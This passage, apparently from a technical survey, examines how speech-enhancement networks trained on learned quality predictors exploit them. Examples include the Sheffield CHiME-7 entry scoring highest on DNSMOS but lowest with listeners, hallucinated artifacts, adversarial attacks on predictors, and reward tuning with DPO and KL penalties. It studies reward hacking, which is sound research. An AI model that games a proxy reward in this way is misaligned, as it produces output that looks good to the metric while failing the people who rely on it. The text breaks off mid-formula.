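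A network can raise SRMR, the ratio of slow to fast energy, by reducing the fast energy or increasing the slow energy. Suppose a recording has 6 units of slow energy and 1 unit of fast energy, for an SRMR of 6. Halving the fast energy raises the score to 12. Doubling the slow energy also raises it to 12, but removes none of the reverberation. In preliminary experiments, the network easily pushed SRMR above 10 by doing both. For comparison, the reverberant test speech scored 6.0, and a network trained with clean speech raised it to 8.0.

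Fu and colleagues therefore added a term that penalizes the output for differing from the input:

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\left[(D(\hat{x})-s)^2 + 0.6\,\lVert \hat{x}-y\rVert_2^2\right]$$

This restraint is crude, because removing reverberation requires changing the recording. With a weight of 0.6, chosen on validation clips, MetricGAN-U reached an SRMR of 8.3. Fifteen listeners rated its output 3.14, compared with 2.92 for the reverberant speech and 2.96 for WPE, a standard method.

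Even with the restraint, some of the rise in SRMR may have come from changes that exploited the metric without removing reverberation. MetricGAN-U scored slightly higher on SRMR than the network trained with clean speech, but its PESQ gain was only about a quarter as large (0.09 against 0.37).

### A contest on real dinner parties

The clearest test of training on DNSMOS came from a 2023 contest, the CHiME-7 UDASE task. Entrants worked on unsupervised domain adaptation for conversational speech enhancement (UDASE), which means adapting a model to a new kind of recording without clean examples of it. The organizers published their analysis in *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task* (Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues, 2024).

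The recordings came from twenty dinner parties in real homes. Four people at each party wore microphones at their ears, and the organizers kept the stretches in which the wearer was not talking, to resemble what a hearing aid user would hear. Contestants had to remove the background noise but keep the room's echo and all the other voices, up to three at once.

For training, contestants received 83 hours of these recordings without clean versions, plus LibriMix, a set of artificial mixtures made from audiobooks. The organizers also built a test set that resembled the parties but had clean originals. They took audiobook speech, added echoes measured in real homes, and mixed in noise from parts of the parties when nobody spoke.

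Three teams submitted five systems. The organizers' baseline, RemixIT, learns from real recordings without a quality score. A "teacher" network, trained on LibriMix, splits each real recording into estimated speech and estimated noise. The program shuffles the noise estimates among the recordings and mixes them with the speech estimates again. A "student" network then learns to recover the estimated speech from these new mixtures. Two teams built on this method, one from Sogang University in Korea and one from Northwestern Polytechnical University and ByteDance in China, while the University of Sheffield team did not.

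Listeners would decide the final ranking, but they could not rate every system, so the organizers used two automatic scores to choose which ones to include in the listening test. The three best teams by DNSMOS OVRL on the real recordings qualified, as did the three best by SI-SDR on the artificial test set. The lists overlapped, leaving four systems. The organizers had announced both scores in advance, so contestants knew that a high DNSMOS would get them into the test.

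### The Sheffield entry

Close, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2023), in *The University of Sheffield CHiME-7 UDASE Challenge Speech Enhancement System*, trained on DNSMOS because the challenge ranked entries mainly by MOS ratings. They kept CMGAN's generator but replaced its PESQ discriminator with one that predicts DNSMOS without the clean speech. The new discriminator takes its input from HuBERT, a network that had already learned to represent speech from 960 hours of audiobooks, rather than from the spectrogram. As in MetricGAN+/-, a third network supplied the discriminator with more varied examples.

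Close and colleagues still trained the generator on waveform and spectrogram errors, which require clean speech, so they used only artificial mixtures and not the 83 hours of party recordings. They used DNSMOS only as a score to maximize and gave up the main advantage of a non-intrusive metric, which is that it needs no clean reference.

They tried each of the three DNSMOS outputs as the training target and submitted the system trained to maximize SIG, the predicted quality of the speech signal. CMGAN-FT is the version they fine-tuned for 20 more epochs on artificial mixtures containing party noise. For the SIG experiments, the table gives DNSMOS on the real recordings and SI-SDR on the artificial test set.

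| Training | SIG | BAK | OVRL | SI-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unprocessed) | 3.48 | 2.92 | 2.84 | 6.6 dB |
| Waveform and spectrogram losses | 3.34 | 3.54 | 2.87 | 6.6 dB |
| The same plus DNSMOS SIG | 3.76 | 3.85 | 3.29 | 4.7 dB |
| The same, fine-tuned | 3.98 | 3.90 | 3.45 | 3.6 dB |
| DNSMOS SIG only | 3.72 | 1.58 | 2.66 | −31.0 dB |

Adding the DNSMOS loss raised all three predicted ratings. The network lowered SIG, the predicted quality of the speech, when trained without this loss, but raised it above that of the unprocessed speech when trained with it. This increase should have looked suspicious, because the best systems in the 2021 noise suppression contest described earlier had hardly improved on the SIG rating of the unprocessed speech.

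The network in the last row was trained only on DNSMOS SIG. Its output kept barely any of the original signal, and the error had more than a thousand times the energy of the speech, yet its SIG score was higher than that of the unprocessed recordings. Training only on BAK raised BAK from 2.92 to 3.78, with an SI-SDR of −67 dB. Training only on OVRL lowered OVRL itself, to 2.70. *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks* (2024) reports a similar result, in which a network trained only on a learned predictor did worse than the noisy input on every intrusive score.

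The submitted systems came from separate training runs with different random starting values. CMGAN-FT scored 3.92 for SIG, 3.93 for BAK and 3.56 for OVRL, far above the other teams' scores. Its SI-SDR was 4.7 dB, lower than that of the unprocessed mixtures, so it qualified for the listening test only because of its DNSMOS scores.

### What the listeners thought

Thirty-two people with normal hearing took the test in a soundproof booth at the University of Sheffield. Leglaive and colleagues divided them into four panels of eight, and each panel rated a different set of 32 clips. Every clip came in five versions, one from each of the four systems and one unprocessed. The listeners heard each version three times, once for each P.835 scale, which gave 1,024 ratings per system on each scale.

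The table shows the average ratings that Close and colleagues list next to the DNSMOS predictions. The comparison is approximate because the organizers computed DNSMOS on a different, larger set of clips with only one speaker at a time.

| System | SIG: DNSMOS | SIG: listeners | BAK: DNSMOS | BAK: listeners | OVRL: DNSMOS | OVRL: listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N&B (Northwestern Polytechnical and ByteDance) | 3.39 | 3.41 | 3.93 | 4.30 | 3.07 | 3.11 |
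| ISDS1 (Sogang) | 3.39 | 3.43 | 3.60 | 3.08 | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Unprocessed | 3.48 | 3.97 | 2.92 | 2.20 | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| RemixIT-VAD (baseline) | 3.28 | 3.02 | 3.62 | 2.97 | 2.84 | 2.45 |
| CMGAN-FT (Sheffield) | 3.92 | 2.63 | 3.93 | 2.75 | 3.56 | 2.14 |

DNSMOS predicted the highest overall quality for CMGAN-FT, 0.72 points above the unprocessed recordings, but listeners rated it lowest, 0.54 points below them. Its SIG rating, which it was trained to raise, fell the most, from 3.97 to 2.63. Its BAK rating was higher than that of the unprocessed recordings, so it removed some noise, but less than any of the other three systems.

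DNSMOS predicted listeners' ratings much more accurately for the other four entries in the table than for CMGAN-FT, the model trained on DNSMOS. The metric error was between −0.04 and 0.39 points for those four, compared with 1.42 points for CMGAN-FT. For N&B, the OVRL prediction was within 0.04 points of the listeners' average. DNSMOS OVRL also ranked the four entries in the same order as the listeners did, apart from a tie between the unprocessed speech and the baseline.

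According to Leglaive and colleagues, the Sheffield models probably learned to raise the score while producing poor-quality speech, since DNSMOS can be unreliable on audio far from its training data. The contest can't prove that the DNSMOS loss made the speech worse, because listeners never heard the same network trained without it. That network might have sounded bad too, as the baseline did. But DNSMOS clearly failed to detect the problem. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026) reports a later test that did include the starting model. The version trained only on DNSMOS won 37% of its comparisons with that model.

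On these recordings, all four systems made the background less intrusive but damaged the speech. At the workshop in August 2023, Leglaive and colleagues announced that two of the four had improved overall quality. They later confirmed this statistically only for N&B. The difference between ISDS1 and the unprocessed speech could be due to chance (p = 0.20), and the other two systems were significantly worse than no processing.

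### The winner also used a metric discriminator

N&B also contained a MetricGAN discriminator, so the contest does not show that every model with a metric loss sounds bad. In *The NWPU-ByteAudio System for CHiME-7 Task 2 UDASE Challenge*, Zhang, Han and colleagues tried both PESQ and DNSMOS as the discriminator's target. On the artificial development set, SI-SDR was 8.83 dB with PESQ and 8.66 dB with DNSMOS. They judged PESQ the better target based on this small difference and describe the final system's discriminator as a predictor of PESQ, so N&B's success is little evidence for training on DNSMOS.

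The discriminator also had much less influence on the result than it has in MetricGAN. The total loss was

$$L = 5\,L_{\text{SI-SNR}} + L_{\text{MAE}} + L_{\text{mag}} + L_{\text{cplx}} + L_{\text{GAN}}$$

where the first four terms measure errors in the waveform and the spectrogram. $L_{\text{SI-SNR}}$ is a measure in decibels much like SI-SDR. Improving it by 1 dB lowers the loss by at least 5, while the discriminator's term can lower the loss by only about 1 in total.

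Zhang and colleagues' system also used the RemixIT method on the real party recordings, a second GAN that added realistic party noise to clean speech, and contrast stretching. On the artificial test set, training on labeled data gave an SI-SDR of 8.79 dB, the noise generator raised it to 9.37 dB, and RemixIT raised it to 12.04 dB. Adding the metric discriminator to the RemixIT stage raised SI-SDR to 12.95 dB and DNSMOS OVRL from 3.04 to 3.07.

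The discriminator was frozen in the RemixIT stage because the real recordings had no true PESQ scores to train it on. In the Quality-Net experiments, a frozen predictor had given the enhancement network misleading scores, but here the other losses probably kept the output close to speech that the discriminator could score reliably. Listeners did not rate N&B without the discriminator, so its contribution to the winning rating is unknown. The result does show that the output of a model trained partly with a metric loss can still sound better than the unprocessed recording.

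### How well did DNSMOS agree with listeners?

DNSMOS agreed poorly with listeners on individual clips. Leglaive and colleagues compared its predictions with listeners' ratings of 115 single-speaker samples and found a correlation of 0.73 for BAK, but 0.50 or less for SIG and OVRL. On Microsoft's own test clips, the correlations had been 0.83 for BAK, 0.71 for SIG and 0.82 for OVRL. CMGAN-FT probably accounts for some of the drop, since DNSMOS predicted high ratings for it and listeners gave it low ones. The dinner-party recordings also differed from those used to train DNSMOS, and the organizers' checks with white noise and clean speech gave further reasons to doubt its predictions.

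DNSMOS did reproduce how the ratings of speech, background and overall quality relate to one another. The pairwise correlations were 0.17, 0.76 and 0.66 for the listener ratings and 0.18, 0.69 and 0.66 for the DNSMOS outputs. A set of predicted ratings can therefore look plausible, because the three relate in the usual way, and still be wrong about the clip.

The older intrusive metrics were more useful here, although the organizers could compute them only on the artificial test set. SI-SDR, PESQ and STOI all ranked the four systems in the same order as the listeners. STOI also ranked the unprocessed speech correctly, between ISDS1 and the baseline, while SI-SDR and PESQ ranked it too low. This evidence comes from one contest with four systems, none of which was trained on STOI. The audio and individual ratings are public in *CHiME-7 UDASE evaluation data* (2024), so developers can test new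 metrics on a model whose DNSMOS scores were misleading.

*SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that had the same problem. Contestants had to extract one person's voice from real conversations in Mandarin and English, given a sample of that voice. The organizers had planned to use DNSMOS OVRL as one of four ranking scores. After the entries came in, listening tests and a reliability analysis showed that contestants had over-optimized it, so the organizers replaced it with the 2020 version of DNSMOS, which contestants did not seem to have targeted. They also disqualified a team that had altered its output waveforms to inflate DNSMOS and a measure of voice similarity without improving the extraction. The 2020 version is not necessarily more accurate, and contestants who expect it next time could train on it too.

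### Predicting several scores at once

After the contest, the Sheffield group tried to improve its system by training on three scores together. In *Multi-CMGAN+/+*, Close, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2023) gave the discriminator three outputs, each predicting a different metric, and trained the generator to maximize all three. They tested four combinations of PESQ and the DNSMOS ratings. They also replaced the spectrogram loss with an SI-SDR loss, which should have discouraged distortion.

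The table again gives DNSMOS on the real party recordings and SI-SDR on the artificial test set.

| Target scores | SIG | BAK | OVRL | SI-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unprocessed) | 3.48 | 2.92 | 2.84 | 6.59 dB |
| SIG (the earlier system, not fine-tuned) | 3.76 | 3.85 | 3.29 | 4.71 dB |
| SIG, BAK and OVRL | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.42 | 3.36 dB |
| SIG, BAK and PESQ | 3.41 | 3.78 | 3.08 | 4.47 dB |
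| SIG, OVRL and PESQ | 3.19 | 3.62 | 2.80 | 0.09 dB |
| BAK, OVRL and PESQ | 3.49 | 3.86 | 3.12 | 6.95 dB |

Training on all three DNSMOS ratings gave the highest predicted overall quality, but the output waveform was 3.2 dB further from the clean speech than the unprocessed mixture. The three ratings come from the same network, so they are likely to share its errors. Including PESQ did not reliably help. With SIG, OVRL and PESQ as targets, SIG and OVRL were lower than for the unprocessed recordings, and SI-SDR fell almost to zero.

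Only the combination without SIG kept SI-SDR above that of the unprocessed mixtures, and it scored higher on SIG than two of the three versions trained to maximize SIG. This fits the listening test, in which SIG was the target and the speech signal was degraded most. But chance may explain some of the differences between combinations. In the contest paper, two runs of the same SIG system with different random starting values scored 4.7 and 7.8 dB, so a gap of about 3 dB can arise even when the target is the same.

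Close and colleagues acknowledge that the lower scores on the artificial set suggest significant distortion. They did not run a listening test, so nobody knows whether people would prefer any of these versions to CMGAN-FT or to the unprocessed recordings.

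## Why do learned quality predictors give high scores to artifacts?

CMGAN-FT got the highest DNSMOS scores and the lowest listener ratings in the CHiME-7 contest, but the contest did not show which changes to the audio had raised the DNSMOS scores. Close, Hain and Goetze, from the same Sheffield team, looked for such changes in a simpler experiment. *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks* describes how they trained one enhancement network eleven times, giving a learned quality predictor more influence each time.

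### From spectral loss to predictor loss

The predictor builds on Whisper, a speech recognizer trained on 680,000 hours of labelled speech. Whisper's encoder turns a recording into a grid of features, and a smaller network converts these into one quality score. Close, Hain and Goetze trained the smaller network on listeners' ratings from three public datasets. The network outputs a mean opinion score (MOS) divided by 5, so 0.2 means bad and 1 means excellent. On three standard test sets, its predictions correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.91 on average, compared with 0.82 for NISQA, a widely used predictor.

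They then froze the predictor and used it in the loss of DPT-FSNet, an enhancement network that masks the complex spectrogram:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{spec}} + (1-\alpha)\left(1-D(\hat{x})\right)^2$$

$L_{\text{spec}}$ measures how far the output's spectrogram is from the clean one, and $D(\hat{x})$ is the predicted quality of the output. At $\alpha=1$ the predictor has no influence, and at $\alpha=0$ it is the only objective. These are some of the results on the VoiceBank-DEMAND test set:

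| Version | Predicted quality | PESQ | STOI | SI-SDR | DNSMOS OVRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 0.67 | – | – | – | 3.88 |
| Noisy speech | 0.58 | 1.97 | 0.92 | 8.44 dB | 3.36 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.65 | 2.99 | 0.95 | 19.82 dB | 3.86 |
| $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.68 | 2.93 | 0.94 | 19.70 dB | 3.95 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.77 | 2.65 | 0.93 | 19.43 dB | 3.84 |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.76 | 2.37 | 0.91 | 17.72 dB | 3.75 |
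| $\alpha=0$ | 0.88 | 1.43 | 0.41 | −29.68 dB | 2.42 |

When trained with the predictor alone, the network destroyed the speech. The error had more than 900 times the energy of the speech, yet the predictor gave the output a score equivalent to a MOS of 4.4, compared with about 3.4 for clean speech. DNSMOS, which was not used in training, gave the output 2.42, lower than the noisy recordings. Close, Hain and Goetze still consider this much too high for audio that no longer resembles the input.

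Giving the spectral loss a small weight ($\alpha=0.1$) prevented the collapse, with STOI at 0.91 and SI-SDR at 17.72 dB. One reason may be that raising the predicted score from 0.76 to 0.88 would lower the total loss by only about 0.04. The spectral error has no upper limit, so even a tenth of it can outweigh that gain once the output stops resembling the speech.

The spectral loss did not stop the network from exploiting the predictor. At every setting below $\alpha=1$, the predicted quality was higher than that of clean speech and PESQ was lower than at $\alpha=1$. A score above that of clean speech is not always suspicious, because the networks remove some noise, mainly breathing, that the clean recordings contain, but here the network had also added artifacts.

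### The sound in the first half second

Spectrograms showed a short, speech-like sound in the first half second of the output. It did not resemble the noise in that part of the input. It looked and sounded the same across recordings, and it grew stronger as $\alpha$ fell. At $\alpha=0$, the rest of the output was meaningless sound.

Close, Hain and Goetze call the sound a hallucination. They believe the predictor had learned from its training data to rate recordings with a similar sound highly, possibly because the sound resembles speech. The enhancement networks then learned to add it because doing so lowered the loss. The sound probably appears at the start because recordings in VoiceBank-DEMAND often begin with a short stretch without speech. Adding it there leaves the speech intact, which probably keeps the spectral loss low.

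This account fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly. One could test it by pasting the sound into the start of other recordings and checking whether the predicted quality rises, much as de Oliveira and colleagues did with the click that raises PESQ.

### What listeners thought of it

Sixteen people rated noisy clips and clips from four versions of the network on the P.835 scales. They heard three clips per condition, which gives 48 ratings per condition on each scale. (The paper's description of the test lists $\alpha=0$ as one of the four versions, but its results are for $\alpha=1$ instead.)

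| Version | Predicted quality (whole test set) | SIG | BAK | OVRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy speech | 0.58 | 4.54 | 2.92 | 3.67 |
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.65 | 4.50 | 4.67 | 4.42 |
| $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.68 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 4.25 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.77 | 4.06 | 3.58 | 3.63 |
| $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.76 | 4.35 | 3.83 | 3.94 |

Listeners ranked the four enhanced versions in the opposite order to the predictor. At $\alpha=0.5$ they rated the enhanced speech about the same in overall quality as the noisy speech, so the artifact had cancelled out the benefit of removing the noise. The artifact barely affected SI-SDR, which was only 0.4 dB lower than at $\alpha=1$, probably because the added sound is short.

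BAK fell by 1.09 points between $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, while SIG fell by 0.44. Close, Hain and Goetze conclude that listeners heard the sound as part of the background and not as damage to the voice.

Listeners preferred $\alpha=0.1$ to $\alpha=0.5$, which is odd because the artifact is stronger at $\alpha=0.1$ and PESQ is lower. This may be chance. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the difference of 0.31 points has a standard error of about 0.18, even if all 48 ratings are independent. They aren't independent, because they come from only three clips, and one clip with an unusually loud artifact could shift the average. The drop of 0.79 points from $\alpha=1$ to $\alpha=0.5$ is more than four standard errors by the same calculation, so it is much more likely to be real. The small drop at $\alpha=0.9$ could also be chance.

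### Sounds unlike the training data

Training a predictor and optimizing its score are different problems. Let $p$ be the distribution of the predictor's training clips and $q(x)$ the average listener rating of clip $x$. The two steps are then

$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[(D(x)-q(x))^2\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_G\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[D(G(y))\right]$$

where $G(y)$ is the enhanced version of the noisy recording $y$. The first step corrects errors only on clips like those in the training set. The second searches everything the enhancement network can produce and, as with Quality-Net, favors sounds that the predictor overrates.

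The Sheffield predictor's training data made this more likely. It learned from about 65,000 clips, more than two thirds of them simulated phone calls. *WhiSQA* (Close, Hong and colleagues, 2025) shows that very highly rated clips are scarce in these datasets. The enhancement loss pushes every output towards a perfect score, where the predictor has the fewest training examples. The predictor gave clean VoiceBank-DEMAND speech 0.67, close to the datasets' average rating of about 0.65, which left a third of the scale above the score for clean speech.

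Optimization can find artifacts that a quality predictor scores highly, though random noise rarely produces them. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) studied UTMOS, a predictor trained on ratings of synthetic speech. Adding random noise to clean recordings lowered both the UTMOS score, from 4.30 to 2.51, and listeners' ratings, from 4.46 to 2.01. Huang and Toda then changed the recordings step by step, moving them further from the originals while keeping the UTMOS score high.

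In one run that changed the waveform directly, the first step added strong white noise, and UTMOS and PESQ both fell sharply. Small adjustments to that noise then raised UTMOS again, while PESQ stayed low. Huang and Toda hypothesize that changing the waveform directly can push the audio outside the range of speech-like sounds. They judged these clips by PESQ and by ear, and their listening test covered a different kind of attack.

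Inaudible changes to a clip can alter its score. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (Lin, Tseng and Tsao, 2022) reports that adding a signal 36 dB weaker than the speech lowered all three DNSMOS ratings of one clip from about 4 to about 1. Thirty-five listeners did no better than guessing when asked to tell pairs containing an altered clip from pairs of identical clips.

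Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, adjusted the finished output of seven enhancement systems to increase the scores from DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and a fourth predictor together. All four scores rose, NISQA's by more than a point, but the score from a fifth predictor, which they had not optimized, changed by at most 0.03. Eleven listeners compared original and adjusted clips from two of the systems and rated the adjusted ones no higher. The adjustments evidently changed features of the audio that affect those four predictors' scores but not people's ratings.

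### Judging speech without a reference

PESQ compares the enhanced speech with the clean recording, so it counts a speech-like sound in a pause as added noise. People can find and fix its flaws because they lie in particular steps, such as level alignment. A learned predictor has no such steps to inspect, since its errors depend on all its weights together.

A predictor without a reference can score a clip only by what it learned from other clips. Close, Hain and Goetze point out that listeners also judge speech by their own idea of what it should sound like. Scoring without a reference can be an advantage. Listeners gave the noisy clips a SIG of 4.54, since noise had not damaged the voice itself, and DNSMOS gave them 4.24, while CSIG, which compares a clip with the clean original, was only 3.34. But listeners also rate a recording lower when it starts with a strange sound, and DNSMOS had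 not learned to do that.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Speech Enhancement with Multi-Metric Supervision from Learned Quality Assessment*, tested the same predictor with and without a reference. They had trained it on more than 500,000 enhanced clips from two contests, so it knew enhanced speech far better than the Sheffield predictor did. It estimates 22 measures, including PESQ, DNSMOS and human MOS. They froze it and used it to fine-tune an enhancement network, with these results on artificial mixtures without reverberation:

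| Training loss | PESQ | SDR |
|---|---|---|
| None (unprocessed) | 1.58 | 9.1 dB |
| Spectral loss | 2.86 | 18.2 dB |
| Predicted scores | 1.04 | 1.6 dB |
| Spectral loss and predicted scores | 2.91 | 18.3 dB |
| Predictor's features, compared with clean speech | 2.90 | 17.9 dB |

Training on the predicted scores alone caused another collapse. The predictor gave one output that contained no speech a PESQ of 4.77, above the maximum for wideband PESQ. The last row uses the same frozen network, but the loss compares the network's internal features for the output with those for the clean speech, which was enough to prevent the collapse.

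For real recordings, Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead penalized differences between the network's output and that of the model they had started from. Training failed to converge without this penalty. With it, DNSMOS fell from 2.71 to 2.70 and NISQA rose from 3.02 to 3.06, so the penalty had prevented nearly all change. They did not test any of the enhanced speech on listeners.

### Hardened predictors

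Another approach is to harden a predictor by training it on examples it gets wrong. Lin and colleagues did this with DNSMOS and more than halved the effect of new perturbations on its scores, but they did not use the hardened version to train an enhancement network.

In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained a small network to alter speech so that SSL-MOS, another learned predictor, would score it higher. They collected the cases in which the score rose by more than 0.3 while an independent measure got worse. Then they retrained SSL-MOS to score the unaltered version higher, and repeated the process three times. For comparison, they retrained another copy of SSL-MOS using random alterations instead. The table shows how an enhancement network changed when they trained it to maximize each predictor's score.

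| Predictor used as the reward | Its own score | PESQ | ESTOI | SI-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SSL-MOS | +0.26 | −0.23 | −0.06 | −6.1 dB |
| Hardened on successful attacks | +0.27 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −5.8 dB |
| Hardened on random alterations | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −5.7 dB |

Hardening the predictor avoided most of the loss in PESQ, but hardening it on random alterations worked at least as well as hardening it on attacks. The PESQ changes varied over the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.17 for the original predictor and 0.13 for the one hardened on attacks. SI-SDR fell by about 6 dB in every case, so all three networks still moved their output far from the clean speech.

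The hardened predictor detected the old exploit but not the new one. It gave the enhancement network 3.72 before the network was trained to maximize a predictor's score, 2.77 after training on the original SSL-MOS, and 3.99 after training on the hardened predictor itself. Direct attacks on the waveform still succeeded on nearly every clip. The predictor's average rank correlation with listeners on other datasets fell from 0.73 to 0.64, with the worst results on noisy speech. Alavi and Williamson did not run a listening test, so it is unknown whether training on the hardened predictor made the enhanced speech sound better.

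In *RRPO*, a study of emotional text-to-speech, a neighboring field, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that a speech generator had learned to add mouth clicks and harsh plosives (the bursts in sounds like "p" and "t") because these raised its score for emotion. They hardened the reward model, partly by training it on deliberately perturbed examples. Twenty listeners rated the generator's naturalness at 3.65 before any reward training, 3.61 after training with the ordinary reward model and 3.81 after training with the hardened one. The hardened model was also trained on 10,000 recordings that people had labelled by emotion, which may account for part of the improvement.

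## Do combined rewards and reinforcement learning prevent exploitation?

Alavi and Williamson tried to repair the predictor. Developers can instead leave the scores unchanged and reward a model for several at once, hoping that an artifact that raises one score will lower another. In 2025 and 2026, developers mostly did this with generative models, which can produce a slightly different output each time they process the same recording. After ordinary training, a program scores several of these outputs, and further training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

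Koizumi and colleagues had trained a network to maximize PESQ in much the same way by 2018. The newer methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and many combine several scores.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Let $p_{\text{ref}}(\hat{x}\mid y)$ be the probability that the starting model turns the noisy recording $y$ into the output $\hat{x}$, and $p_\theta(\hat{x}\mid y)$ the same probability for the model in training. Training maximizes

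$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\hat{x})\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models behave identically. It grows as the new model favors outputs that the starting model rarely produced. If training reached the exact maximum, the result would be

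$$p^*(\hat{x}\mid y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(\hat{x}\mid y)\,e^{R(\hat{x})/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model produces version A of our cafeteria clip ten times as often as version B, and B's reward is 0.5 higher. With $\beta=1$, the odds of B over A rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}\approx 1.65$, so A is still about six times as common as B. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is $e^{5}\approx 148$, and B becomes about 15 times as common as A.

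The penalty works the same way whether B scores higher because it sounds better or because it contains an artifact that the metric overrates. It protects most against sounds that the starting model almost never makes, but an artifact that the model already makes occasionally can become common with little penalty.

Kumar, Perrault and Williamson (2024), in *Using RLHF to align speech enhancement approaches to mean-opinion quality scores*, tuned MetricGAN+ and CMGAN with a KL penalty. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but here the feedback came from the quality predictor NISQA. They added slight random noise to each mask to vary the outputs, and rewarded outputs that scored higher than the starting model's. They also kept a spectrogram loss alongside the reward.

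CMGAN's NISQA score on VoiceBank-DEMAND rose from 4.65 to 4.73 and its SI-SDR from 20.02 to 20.28 dB, while PESQ stayed at 3.39. Rewarding PESQ instead raised NISQA to 4.72, and rewarding the sum of both raised it to 4.71. Kumar and colleagues call the combined reward subpar, but these differences are too small to rank the three rewards. The model had changed little from its starting point, and the researchers did not run a listening test.

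### Learning from pairs of outputs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without computing rewards during training. It needs pairs of outputs for the same recording, a winner $\hat{x}^+$ and a loser $\hat{x}^-$. Solving the formula for $p^*$ for the reward gives

$$R(\hat{x})=\beta\log\frac{p^*(\hat{x}\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\hat{x}\mid y)}+\text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every output of one recording. The Bradley-Terry model, which earlier turned strengths into the probability of winning a comparison, depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. Training minimizes

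$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{x}^+\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\hat{x}^+\mid y)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{x}^-\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\hat{x}^-\mid y)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the winner 7.4 times as likely and the loser a twentieth as likely, the logarithms are about 2 and −3. With $\beta=0.1$ the bracket is then 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

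Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback*, applied DPO to GenSE, a language model that generates speech as a sequence of tokens, each a code for a short stretch of sound. For each recording, they sampled 32 outputs, scored them with UTMOS, and used the top four as winners and the bottom four as losers. They trained for only 400 updates and kept GenSE's original loss, which rewards predicting the tokens of the clean speech.

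On reverberant recordings, UTMOS rose from 2.03 to 2.86. Scores from two predictors that weren't used to choose the preference pairs also rose, NISQA from 2.51 to 2.82 and DNSMOS OVRL from 3.16 to 3.32. More training on the original loss alone barely changed the scores, so the gains came from the preference pairs.

Twenty volunteers then compared the model's output before and after tuning on 30 recordings without reverberation. They cast 378 of 600 votes for the tuned model and preferred it on 23 recordings. Tuning on a single predictor can therefore produce speech that people like better. But the volunteers were asked about naturalness and listening comfort, and tuning also made the output less similar to the original speaker's voice. On recordings without reverberation, a measure of voice similarity fell from 0.691 to 0.667, and to 0.651 when Li and colleagues dropped the original loss.

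### Pairs on which four scores agree

A pair of outputs can also have to satisfy several metrics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, kept a pair only if the winner beat the loser on all four of these scores:

- NISQA.
- DNSMOS.
- SpeechBERTScore, which compares the spoken content with that of the clean recording by means of a speech network's internal features.
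- Speaker similarity, which compares the voice with the one in the clean recording.

The researchers tuned three kinds of generative model to repair noise, echoes, clipping and missing frequencies. The table shows results for one of them, AnyEnhance, after training on pairs chosen using all four scores or only one.

| Scores that chose the pairs | DNSMOS OVRL | NISQA | SpeechBERTScore | Speaker similarity |
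|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.136 | 4.308 | 0.829 | 0.924 |
| All four | 3.267 | 4.639 | 0.834 | 0.935 |
| DNSMOS OVRL | 3.274 | 4.459 | 0.820 | 0.928 |
| NISQA | 3.177 | 4.715 | 0.811 | 0.930 |
| SpeechBERTScore | 3.121 | 4.364 | 0.861 | 0.929 |
| Speaker similarity | 3.107 | 4.381 | 0.841 | 0.936 |

Training on a single score raised that score the most but lowered at least one other. Training on unanimous pairs, in which one output was better than the other on all four scores, raised all four. In a flow-matching model, the unanimous pairs even raised each score more than training on that score alone did, perhaps because outputs that differ on four measures at once tend to differ more clearly.

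Ten raters, most of them speech researchers, judged each pair of outputs from a tuned model and its starting version. Zhang and colleagues report that the raters preferred the tuned models, which won up to 54.5% of comparisons on audiobook speech. On singing the tuned models won only 30 to 49%, so if they were ahead, many comparisons must have ended in ties. Nobody listened to the single-score versions, so the only evidence that unanimous pairs work better than single-score pairs comes from the same four scores used to choose the pairs.

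AnyEnhance collapsed when the winner in every pair was the clean recording instead of an output chosen by a metric. The DPO loss also falls when the loser becomes less likely, and the model learned to suppress everything it would normally produce. GenSE did not collapse in the same test, probably because it was still being trained on its original loss as well, but it hardly improved.

### Comparing outputs within a group

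DPO usually relies on pairs made in advance, which may no longer resemble what the model produces later in training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates new outputs throughout. For each recording it samples $G$ outputs and computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mu}{s}$$

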